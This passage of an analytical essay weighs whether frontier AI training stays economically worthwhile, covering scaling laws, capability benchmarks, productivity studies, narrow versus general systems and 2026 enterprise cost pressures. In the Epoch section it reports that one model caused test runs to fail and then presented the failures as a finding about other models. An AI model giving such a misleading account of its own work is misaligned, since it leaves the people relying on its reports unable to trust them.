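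This reply answers the charge that developers have no basis for their claims, but progress in AI research is still some way from human-level AI. The survey also does not rule out success by other methods, including ones that today's models help researchers discover.

Promotional claims can persuade investors whether or not they are correct, so they might keep frontier funding going for years. But investors who expected AGI by 2028, for example, might leave if it had not arrived by 2030, even if ordinary sales were growing. Funding could then fall faster than in a market where each model had to pay for itself.

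The sincere belief of a company's leaders may last longer. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, so outside shareholders could not easily force it to stop training new models and rely on income from the old ones. The company had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, but it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so it would still need continuing sales or new investment, however strong its founders' conviction.

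## How much useful capability extra training still buys

Customers will pay more for a frontier model only if it does something for them that a cheaper one does not. People measure that difference in several ways, including prediction error, test scores, the length of the jobs a model can finish and the time it saves a worker. The frontier model's advantage can shrink on one measure while it grows on another.

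### Why each improvement costs more than the last

A language model's prediction error, called loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. The error on a single token is 0.69 if that probability was 50 percent and 2.30 if it was 10 percent.

As training computation increases, the error falls along a curve called a power law. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version, with coefficients from earlier research:

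error = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is the number of calculations in the training run. No amount of training can get below 1.7, because a writer could always have chosen a different word.

A training run of 10²⁰ calculations gives an error of 2.55, which is 0.85 above the floor. Ten times as much computation removes 30 percent of that 0.85, or about 0.26. Another tenfold increase removes 30 percent of what is left, about 0.18, and the next removes about 0.12. Each time, the developer pays ten times as much for a smaller improvement. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 87 times as much computation.

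These diminishing returns are measured in prediction error, not money. If the hardest tasks are worth the most, as opponents of the sufficiency argument believe, a small reduction in error could still be very profitable.

### How a fixed budget catches up

Gundlach and colleagues use the power law to compare two developers. Both start with $1,000, enough for 10²⁰ calculations. One spends $1,000 on every later model too, and its models are the "meek" ones of the title. The other, the frontier developer, keeps increasing its budget. The gap between their errors after *t* years is:

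gap = A × [(g_a × g_h)ᵗ × C₀]^(−α) − A × [(g_a × g_h × g_i)ᵗ × C₀]^(−α)

A is 1,070, α is 0.155 and C₀ is the starting 10²⁰ calculations. The other terms are yearly growth factors. Better hardware gives 1.4 times as many calculations per dollar each year (g_h), and better algorithms make each calculation count for 2.8 times as much (g_a). Both developers benefit from these, but only the frontier developer also increases its spending, by a factor of about 3.57 a year (g_i). Its effective compute therefore grows 14-fold a year, compared with about fourfold for the developer on a fixed budget.

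| Year | Frontier spending | Error on the fixed budget | Frontier error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years, when the model on the fixed budget typically gives the right token 18 percent less probability than the frontier model. By year 20 the difference is about 1 percent. The gap narrows because the frontier model has almost reached the floor, while the cheaper model is still improving.

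The last row cannot happen, because one developer would be spending about as much as the whole world produces in a year. Well before that point, extra spending reduces error very little. An investor who cared only about prediction error would have refused to fund any budget increase after year 5. Without those increases, the frontier developer would be spending $580,000 in year 10 instead of $336 million, and its error would be 1.74 instead of 1.71.

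The cheaper model falls more years behind the frontier model, even though the difference in their error shrinks. In year 10 it matches the frontier model of about five years earlier, and in year 20 it is almost ten years behind. The lag hardly affects the error because frontier models improve so little in the later years. Real developers of cheaper models also increase their budgets, so they trail by much less.

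Evidence from actual models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the scores of the best models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had moved very close to those of the best models at any price. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough guide to training computation, instead of price, the gap seemed constant or growing.

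The argument also assumes that models are trained only to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models on their own attempts at problems and on text written by other models, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result applies to this kind of training. A small average error can also hide an important weakness. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that cannot add may have nearly the same average error as one that can.

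### When error converges but ability does not

In a later paper, the same three researchers and two colleagues found that the result depends on how a customer measures usefulness. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call a measure P "meek" if the frontier model's advantage on it eventually disappears:

P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0 as t increases, for any growth factors b > a > 1

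Here *b* is the yearly growth in the frontier developer's effective compute and *a* is the yearly growth in its cheaper rival's. Every measure with a maximum, such as a score out of 100, passes this test because both models eventually get close to the maximum. A measure with no maximum generally passes only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which rises by only 0.69 between 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ calculations. Fogelson and colleagues call measures that fail the test "mighty".

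Two hypothetical software engineers illustrate the difference. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct. The AI's success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so she will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest job the AI can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. Jobs have no maximum length, so he keeps benefiting from better models.

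The same error rate can determine both a model's accuracy on a single step and the length of job it can finish. Suppose a job consists of independent steps and the model cannot correct its mistakes. If it gets 1 percent of steps wrong, it has an even chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps. At 0.1 percent, the job can be about 693 steps long. If a cheap model's error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent while the frontier model's falls from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent, the gap between them in single-step accuracy shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points, but the gap in job length grows from about 620 steps to about 6,200.

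Fogelson and colleagues also projected the gap using data from METR, which measures how long a task takes people when a model has an even chance of completing it. They assumed that this length doubles every seven months for frontier models. The cheaper developer keeps its spending at the level of GPT-4, released in March 2023, so its models follow the same path at 55 percent of the speed. Their formulas give these results:

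| Years after GPT-4 | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | Task length, frontier | Task length, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89% | 56% | 11 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 8 | 99.8% | 92% | 1,300 hours | 18 hours |
| 12 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 154,000 hours | 250 hours |

A customer with one-hour tasks would see a large difference in 2027 and almost none in 2035, even though the difference in task length would have grown by then from about ten hours to more than 70 years of full-time work. Fogelson and colleagues describe these figures as stylised estimates, not forecasts. The real trend may be faster, at least for now. According to *moving faster than policy*, Anthropic reported in 2026 that the length of task AI can reliably complete was doubling every four months.

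Investors' return on extra training depends on which measure of capability customers will pay for. Outspending rivals gives a developer only a temporary advantage if that measure has a maximum, but a lasting one if it has no maximum and customers have a use for the extra capability. For a customer whose longest job takes ten hours, a model that can work alone for 1,300 hours is worth no more than one that can work alone for 18.

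In a contest, even a tiny lead can be valuable. A chess program on a cheap phone can beat any human player, so people who just want an opponent have no reason to pay for a stronger one, but someone entering a tournament against other programs does. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. The frontier developer could keep winning such contracts even after its lead in quality had become very small.

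### What better models add to people's work

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) tested how much a model's training affects the people who use it. In the experiment, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 short tasks, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Experienced colleagues marked the translations, and translators earned bonuses for high marks. Having a model cut the average time per task from about ten minutes to seven. Among translators with a model, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with 12.3 percent less time per task and marks 0.18 standard deviations higher.

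Better models helped weaker translators most. Translators who had been slower than average on a first task without AI saved 21.1 percent of their time for each tenfold increase in computation, while faster translators saved 4.9 percent. A company that employs excellent translators therefore has less reason to pay for a frontier model than one with weaker translators.

The second experiment covered more occupations. Merali (2025), in a paper also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract. Those with AI used one of 13 models. Each year of model progress was associated with an 8 percent reduction in task time, and each tenfold increase in training computation with a 6.3 percent reduction. Merali attributes 56 percent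 of the yearly gain to more computation and the rest to better methods.

These effects are much smaller than the 30 percent reduction in removable error that the power law predicts for the same increase in computation, but they could still be worth a great deal. Suppose a developer spends $40 billion on training instead of $4 billion, and the new model saves 6.3 percent of its users' time. The saving covers the extra $36 billion if people use the model for work worth about $570 billion, which is roughly 1 percent of the world's annual wages. But if the developer can charge users only a tenth of what they save, they must use the model for $5.7 trillion of work before it recovers the extra spending.

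Merali found that access to AI improved the quality of people's work by about a third of a standard deviation, and by about the same amount whichever model they used. When the models worked alone, those trained with more computation produced better work. Merali concludes that people stop once the work seems good enough, which limits what they gain from a better model. If so, a company that uses AI only to assist its staff may gain little quality by paying for a better model, while one that lets AI work alone could gain much more.

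Merali's participants used a simple chat window, and their models had little access to other software. AI raised their earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on writing and analysis but by only $0.34 on tasks that involved several steps and other tools. Newer models can operate software directly, so the experiment probably understates what they add to that kind of work.

### Whether a model can do the whole job

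OpenAI's GDPval is one of the broadest benchmarks of how well models do real work without a person to guide them. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that it covers about 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations, including legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans. Experts compared the models' work with that of human professionals. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, who developed the test, found that frontier models were improving at a roughly steady rate and that the best models' work was approaching expert quality.

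At about the same time, a test of complete freelance projects gave a very different result. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale AI. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a sample of 240 projects from 358 freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

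Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results from July 2026:

| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard | Usual spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 |

Better training does not explain the whole increase, because the newer agents could also operate professional software, and a separate agent criticised each piece of work before they submitted it.

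A more capable model is not necessarily the cheaper way to get a job done. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, but it had three times the budget. If both had spent their full budgets, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 with Fable 5 and $600 with Opus 4.8, including the money spent on failures. The freelancers' projects were worth about $600 on average. The real costs could be much lower, because the agents did not always spend their full budgets and a client could avoid the kinds of project they usually fail at. But the calculation leaves out the cost of checking the work.

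The Remote Labor Index is also evidence against using task length as a general measure of ability. Models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish some long programming and digital art projects in minutes, but failed at shorter jobs such as transcribing music. METR's time-horizon measure works better for programming than for freelance work in general, so developers cannot assume that a model with a longer time horizon will be able to do more of the work in every market.

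Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, including designing graphics, planning research and building interactive data tools. Each model had one attempt at each task, with about as much background information as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

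In one case GPT-6 Astra set other models' output limit too low, so 22 percent of its test runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. An expert would have to catch the mistake, as in Epoch's experiment on inventing a training technique.

The same test shows how a modest improvement can make a large difference. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A model that meets 65 percent of a task's requirements instead of 40 percent might save an employee some time, but if it meets all of them, nobody has to redo the task. The gain from extra training therefore depends on how many tasks models are close to completing in full.

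Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the latest, had met the standard Epoch expects of an employee by November. The test was small and limited to a single research organisation, so it provides little evidence about work such as bookkeeping or customer service.

The best models have a much clearer advantage on longer simulated work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in nine-hour workdays with changing responsibilities and company rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4 percent, while 13 models completed fewer than 20 percent. A company that wanted an AI to work unsupervised for a day would have had very few models to choose from.

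### The current trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models given different tests. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Mantell and Stewart put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at the top in October, with 169 each. In November, Epoch AI reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. At the earlier rate, a five-point increase would have taken about four months. The best models are therefore still improving quickly, with no sign of levelling off in the index.

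The cost of progress can change from year to year even when the index rises steadily. Fogelson and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of score rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. If that relationship continues, each extra point requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor. Better hardware and algorithms provide part of the increase, and developers have to pay for the rest.

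An overall score also hides differences that matter to customers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A software company might have had good reason to prefer Fable 5.1, despite its lower overall score.

Cheaper models are improving too. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of the index in October, close to the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. The best closed models had since reached 171. On Epoch's workplace tasks, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined work that suited frontier models best.

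### Better at old tasks or able to do new ones

Extra training can make a model better at work that cheaper models already do, or let it do work that they cannot. Suppose a client pays $600 for an acceptable project. If a cheap model succeeds 95 percent of the time and a frontier model 99 percent, the frontier model adds an average of $24 per project. If the cheap model never succeeds and the frontier model succeeds 95 percent of the time, the frontier model adds an average of $570. These figures leave out the price of using the models.

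The frontier model's advantage is already small for much everyday work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but thinks it is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. The research firm SemiAnalysis built its GDPx benchmark from 206 tasks in fields where frontier models should matter most, such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity, and left out industries such as property and government. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write that many tasks already "can't justify paying for Fable 5.2", and they expect AI's effects to become even more uneven across the economy.

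In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked, AI-made proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the computer-checked version in November, when OpenAI had still not released the 1,147-page written proof. Mathematicians had tried to solve the problem for decades, so the AI did more than produce familiar work faster or at lower cost. No cheaper model had found the proof, though nobody has shown that one could not have done so with enough time and guidance.

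A proof like this is hard to turn into income. The result settles half of a problem that carries a $1 million prize for a complete solution, and the whole prize would cover only 1/4,000 of the cost of a $4 billion training run. Once a proof is public, anyone can use it without paying the developer, and nobody needs to prove the theorem again. But a company that designs chips has new problems to solve with every generation and can keep the solutions private. If the ability that produced the proof also helps with such problems, the developer can sell that ability many times.

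## Whether narrow systems can replace general ones

A frontier developer can spread the cost of training one general system over thousands of kinds of work. A company that builds narrow systems has to pay for data, training and testing for each new task, though each system is usually smaller and cheaper to run. The argument that narrow systems are sufficient is stronger if they cost less overall and still cover most of what customers need.

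### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the most detailed case for specialised AI. It proposes Comprehensive AI Services, in which each service is an AI system that performs a bounded task and then stops. A translation service, for example, might know a great deal of history, chemistry and engineering because that knowledge improves translations, but it would use the knowledge only to translate. A system with a narrow task can therefore need very broad training, and may not be cheap to build.

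Other services would build new ones. When a customer wanted something no existing system could do, these development services would clarify the request, suggest a design, train and test a product, and upgrade it as users reported problems. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a surface and each service as a tile covering part of it, with development services adding tiles to fill the gaps. The first customer for a new service would have to wait while the development service gathered data and trained the system. As development services took over more AI research, they would also improve the methods for building services, including themselves.

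He contrasts this arrangement with an AGI agent, by which he means a single system that pursues goals in the world and improves by modifying itself. In his view, such an agent would have "no compelling value" because people want AI to do particular jobs, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single job requires every ability. Customers will keep wanting new things, but development services can supply them. An AGI agent would need all the same abilities in one system, which would be harder to build and test and would give customers nothing extra.

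Drexler is arguing about how to organise advanced AI, and he doesn't predict that progress will stop. He equates "comprehensive" with "general", so a complete set of services could do everything expected of human-level AI. Somebody would still have to pay for development services good enough to do AI research. If he is right, funding moves from one kind of system to another. His argument is weaker against frontier models than against AGI agents, because a model that answers requests for a fee is much closer to his idea of a service.

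Somebody might build the general agent anyway. A programmer could connect a service that writes plans to one that carries them out, and give both access to all the other services. A government or company that hoped to overpower its rivals would have a motive to do this even if ordinary customers had no use for the result. Drexler accepted much of this. He thought that people would probably build AGI unless someone prevented it, because so many want to, and that advanced services would make it easier to build. If connecting the services cost little, weak demand for the agent would not be much of an obstacle.

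### How finely work divides

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Robin Hanson, the economist who replied to Ford, reduces the disagreement to a question about "lumps", groups of tasks that one system does much more efficiently than several separate systems could. He compares the question to a company's choice between making a part and buying it. Companies tend to make what they must coordinate closely with the rest of their work and buy what they can easily specify in a contract. Most scholars now think that large size brings too few advantages for a few giant firms to absorb each industry, contrary to what Marx and Engels expected. Hanson expects AI to remain divided for similar reasons.

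His comparison gives a rough way to sort tasks. A company can easily buy the translation of manuals as a separate service, because it can say exactly what it wants and check the result. But when it plans a product launch, decisions about price, advertising and stock all affect one another, so it would have trouble specifying each part separately. A general system that handled the whole plan would have an advantage.

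Hanson quotes several critics who expect larger, more general systems. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, thought that a system trained end to end, which learns the whole route from raw input to final answer, usually beats one that engineers assemble from parts. He expected separate services to arrive first because they need less computing, but thought a single system would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. Another critic argued that combining services is more efficient when many of them need similar abilities, and that fitting modules together for a new task takes a broad understanding of the world.

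Drexler wanted people to check the smaller goals into which AI divided a large project, such as curing cancer. Peter McCluskey worried that these checks might delay the project by hours or by months. Where delays are expensive, customers may pay for a system that needs fewer checks.

Drexler's report partly answers these objections. Drexler points out that organic chemistry has little to do with customer relations, so a system gains little by learning them together. He also describes a Google translation model that contained thousands of small networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, and during training the networks came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them roles. Division of labour was efficient even within what looked like a single task. But Google trained the parts together as one system, so the example supports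 specialisation inside a large model better than it supports a market of separate narrow products.

Since then, Shah's forecast has held up better in language than in games. General language models now translate, write software and answer medical questions, and their developers did not have to build a separate system for each task. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), an essay on Drexler's report, noted that Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo were different AIs and saw no reason to write one that did both jobs.

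### When one general system is cheaper

The cost comparison depends on what each new task adds. With narrow systems, the customer or developer pays the full set-up cost every time. With a general system, somebody pays a large shared cost once, each task needs a little adaptation and testing, and every use costs more. The number of tasks at which the general system becomes cheaper is:

shared training cost ÷ (set-up saving per task − extra running cost per task)

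Suppose each task needs its own narrow system, which costs $2 million to set up and 20 cents per million tokens to run. The general model costs $4 billion to train and $4 per million tokens to run, as in the earlier examples, plus $100,000 to prepare for each task. If each task uses 100 billion tokens over its life, the general model saves $1.9 million per task on set-up but costs $380,000 more to run, a net saving of $1.52 million. At that rate, it recovers its training cost and becomes cheaper than the narrow systems at about 2,630 tasks.

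A model with customers throughout the economy could reach that number of tasks. GDPval alone covers about half as many, from only 44 occupations. A bank or hospital with just 50 tasks to automate can share the model's cost with other customers by buying access to it.

The number of tokens each task uses matters as much as the number of tasks. If each task used 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the general system's extra running cost would be $1.9 million, cancelling its saving on set-up. Above that volume, narrow systems are cheaper however many tasks there are. OpenRouter carries 500 billion tokens in about half an hour, so a large company could easily have a few tasks that big. It would also have many small tasks, such as answering an unusual letter from a regulator, where it would never recover the cost of a narrow system.

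A narrow system also has to compete with cheaper general models. Suppose the company could use GPT-6 Luna, at 50 cents per million generated tokens, and it did the job well enough. A narrow system would then save only 30 cents per million tokens, and the company would have to generate about 6.3 trillion tokens to recover the extra $1.9 million in set-up costs. Falling prices for general models can therefore take business from narrow systems as well as from frontier models.

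The example leaves out upkeep, which is often a larger burden for a collection of narrow systems than for one general model. A change in the law might require a company to retrain and test dozens of narrow systems. With a general model, it might only need to change the instructions. But a new version of a general model can change its behaviour in every task at once, so the company has to test them all.

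### How general models made specialisation cheaper

Drexler returned to his proposal about four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and had not expected one technology to provide so many of them. He had also argued that combining such varied abilities in one system would add complexity for little benefit. He now wrote that language models undercut that argument "significantly (but not decisively)", and that, given these models, general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

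He still thought his model described the industry well, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, and often connect them to other software. In his words, "Generality facilitates specialization." Sorting complaints and reading contracts, for example, both require understanding ordinary language. Two companies that train systems for these tasks from scratch both pay to teach the same skills, but if they start with a general model, each pays only for the extra work its own task requires.

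In the cost example, suppose that adapting an existing model reduces the set-up cost of a narrow system from $2 million to $300,000, most of it for data and testing. Each adaptation saves $1.7 million, so a shared base that cost $100 million to train would pay for itself after 59 tasks. The adapted system would also recover its extra set-up cost over the $4 general model after about 53 billion tokens, instead of 500 billion.

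A better base model can make many tasks cheaper to automate at once, so automation might spread in bursts as better general models are released, rather than one task at a time. It would also depend on the few developers able to pay for the base model. Drexler's services could still come from thousands of companies, but many would be selling adapted versions of the same few models.

This weakens the claim that narrow systems can do without general ones, but it doesn't guarantee funding for frontier models. A company that adapts an open-weight model may pay its developer nothing. And if last year's base model is good enough for sorting complaints, demand for complaint sorting gives nobody a reason to train a better base model. Sales of narrow systems help fund the next frontier model only if a better base model noticeably improves those systems and its developer can charge for it.

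### BloombergGPT against GPT-4

Tests on financial text show that a specialised model can gain a lead and quickly lose it. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a test of whether training on high-quality financial data would improve results on financial tasks. By the paper's figures, training the model took about 55 percent as much computation as training GPT-3. It would have cost roughly $2.5 million at the price per calculation used in the $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3.

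GPT-4 came out the same month as that paper. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT and with models that other researchers had each trained for one task. The table gives scores out of 100. The last row shows the percentage of correct answers, and the other rows show a measure that penalises both missed items and false ones.

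| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging opinion in financial news and posts | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Identifying relationships in company filings | Not tested | 47 | 56 |
| Answering linked questions that need arithmetic | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT, a model built for finance, on three of the four tasks where both had scores, without special training in finance. The largest gap was in arithmetic and reasoning, skills that GPT-4 could learn outside finance. GPT-4 cost at least 40 times as much to train, but OpenAI could recover that money from customers in every industry, while Bloomberg had to justify its model by its value in finance. The comparison is approximate because BloombergGPT's scores come from its own developers.

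The models trained for a single task did much better than BloombergGPT. They clearly beat GPT-4 at classifying headlines and at extracting names and relationships, and nearly matched it at judging opinion. In these tasks the answer has a fixed form, and a model can learn the required labels from examples. Li and colleagues suggest that the training methods for general chatbots were not designed to improve this kind of skill. On questions about financial reports, GPT-4 clearly beat the specialised model, though human experts did better than both.

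The best system for finding names was a simple statistical model, but it was also the most sensitive to its training data. It scored 83 when trained on financial agreements similar to those in the test, while the same kind of model scored 17 when trained on a general collection of text. A company that relies on such a system has to collect new examples whenever its documents change much, so it may have to pay the set-up cost again.

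Frontier models have improved greatly since 2023, so the exact margins are out of date, but the results still count against training a fairly large model for a whole industry. BloombergGPT was too small to compete with GPT-4 at reasoning, and it covered too many tasks to compete with the single-task models at sorting and extraction.

### Small models inside agents

AI agents may call a language model separately at each step of a job. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at NVIDIA, argues that most of these steps need only a small model. A small model here is one that can run at a practical speed on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 usually meant one with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

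An agent might call a model thousands of times to choose a software command and fill in the details, and the software accepts the command only in an exact format. A large general model can produce many formats and occasionally uses the wrong one, so a small model trained on the right one may be more dependable. A company could start with a large model, save its successful calls (leaving out confidential data), and use them to train a small replacement.

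The paper estimates that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs between a thirtieth and a tenth as much as running one with 70 billion to 175 billion. Adapting the small model takes a few hours on a specialised chip. Ten hours would cost $20 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, so nearly all of the set-up cost would be for data preparation, testing and staff.

Its clearest example of a specialised model beating frontier models is xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the software company Salesforce that outscored GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at choosing and using software tools. Those were leading models in 2024 but are no longer at the frontier, so the result is better evidence about the value of specialisation than about the present gap between specialised and frontier models.

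Several of the other examples are small general models. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched models with 30 billion on tests of common sense and programming, and ran about 15 times as fast. The largest SmolLM2 model, with 1.7 billion, matched models with 70 billion from two years earlier. These results show how quickly a given level of ability gets cheaper, but not that a system benefits from being narrow. The paper also draws on many separate studies that used different tests, so it cannot give a single measure of how much of an agent's work small models could take over.

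*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* also presents the opposing case. Among models of the same generation, larger ones generally understand language better, and studies have found that they can outperform small models trained from scratch for a particular task. The financial tests are consistent with this, since most of the single-task winners had learned from large amounts of general text before they were trained to classify headlines or find relationships.

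Even advocates of small models leave some work to large ones. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default and large ones for reasoning that combines several pieces of information, for judgements that affect safety, and for drawing conclusions from very long documents. It adds that an agent's bottleneck is often coordinating its steps and moving data between programs. A more capable model would do little to speed up such a job.

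If companies follow this advice, they will mix small and large models, and frontier developers will lose the business of handling many simple steps. The harder steps include much of the work of deciding what to do next, which is also needed to coordinate a collection of narrow systems. The evidence that narrow systems can replace a general model completely is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they can replace it in most of its calls.

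### Chess, speech and driving

Narrow systems have had some of their greatest successes outside language models. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AI's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how an early version of ChatGPT played chess so badly that it often broke the rules. Connecting it to Stockfish, a specialised chess program, would make it better than any human player, because Stockfish would choose the moves while the language model handled the conversation. Customers therefore have no reason to pay for a language model that has learned to play brilliant chess by itself.

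Narrow systems have also succeeded at recognising pictures and speech, and they were cheap to train. Drexler cites a Google system that did about as well as people at sorting images into 1,000 categories, and Deep Speech 2, from the Chinese company Baidu, which approached or exceeded human accuracy in transcribing English and Mandarin. He estimates that training each system took about 10¹⁹ calculations, which a $150,000 machine from 2017 could do in less than three hours at full speed. If the machine lasted three years in constant use, those hours would cost about $16. Google's translation system took 100 times as much computation, which would cost about $1,600 on the same basis.

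The full development costs were far higher, since these figures exclude salaries, data, electricity and failed experiments, and real machines seldom run at full speed. But the finished systems were extremely cheap to use. Drexler estimated that the same machine had enough computing power to transcribe a million conversations at once. A general model could compete without being much better than people at transcription, but it would have to offer something else, such as understanding what the speakers had agreed to do.

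Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and for speech recognition people can supply millions of recordings with correct transcripts. Driving is also a single task, but it is much harder to specify because a car has to cope with rare events that nobody thought to include in its training. Drexler notes that a developer can combine the experience of many cars and learn from millions of miles a day. If each mile cost $1, a million miles a day would cost $365 million a year, before counting any fares the cars earned. A narrow system for driving can therefore need the long-term investment that people usually associate with frontier models, and that money would not come from a language developer's customers.

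## What buyers choose when a cheaper system is available

In spring 2026 many companies used AI heavily and got larger bills than they had planned for. By summer they could buy cheaper general models that were nearly as capable as the best ones, so they had to decide how much a frontier model was worth to them. Their choices are a direct test of whether customers stop paying for greater capability once something cheaper will do.

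### From tokenmaxxing to a price war

For a few months, technology executives treated heavy AI use as a sign of a good employee. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes an internal competition at Meta that rewarded employees for using tokens. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. According to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026), the businesses most committed to AI were spending around $7,500 per employee every month.

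PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, gives two main causes for the rising bills. Companies were moving from chatbots to agents, which need far more computing, and AI developers were replacing flat subscriptions with charges per token. A consultant at Bain & Company told O'Brien that her clients' token costs were doubling almost every other month. At $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, a company would pay $4 million a month. If that doubled every two months, the monthly bill would reach $256 million after a year.

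By June, Amazon, Walmart, Cisco, Uber and Meta had capped AI use, discouraged waste or pushed staff towards cheaper models, according to the Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’*. Uber's limit was $1,500 a month per employee. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 40 percent said AI had cut their costs by less than a tenth. In Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026), an Amazon executive compared the shock at AI bills to the early days of cloud computing, when delighted customers suddenly noticed how much they were spending. Cloud computing kept growing after that, but Amazon has an interest in the comparison because it sells cloud computing.

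Chinese open-weight models gave these companies an alternative. O'Brien writes that Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM nearly matched the top American models at a fraction of the price. By June, Chinese models were processing more tokens on OpenRouter than American ones. Inside Retail's *Why are tech giants rethinking expensive AI models* reports that open-source models' share of OpenRouter's tokens had reached 65 percent that month, up from 34 percent.

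American developers responded by lowering prices. On 22 September, OpenAI released new versions of its cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, at half the previous price for its top business customers. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the same day and said it cost about 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, notes that xAI had launched a model that competed on price a day earlier, and that the new releases removed much of its advantage.

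Cawley (2026) reported in *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* that most businesses were still paying significantly more than they had expected, even though tokens had become cheaper. Two months earlier, Mills thought the shock over AI bills already felt like a distant memory.

### What company surveys found

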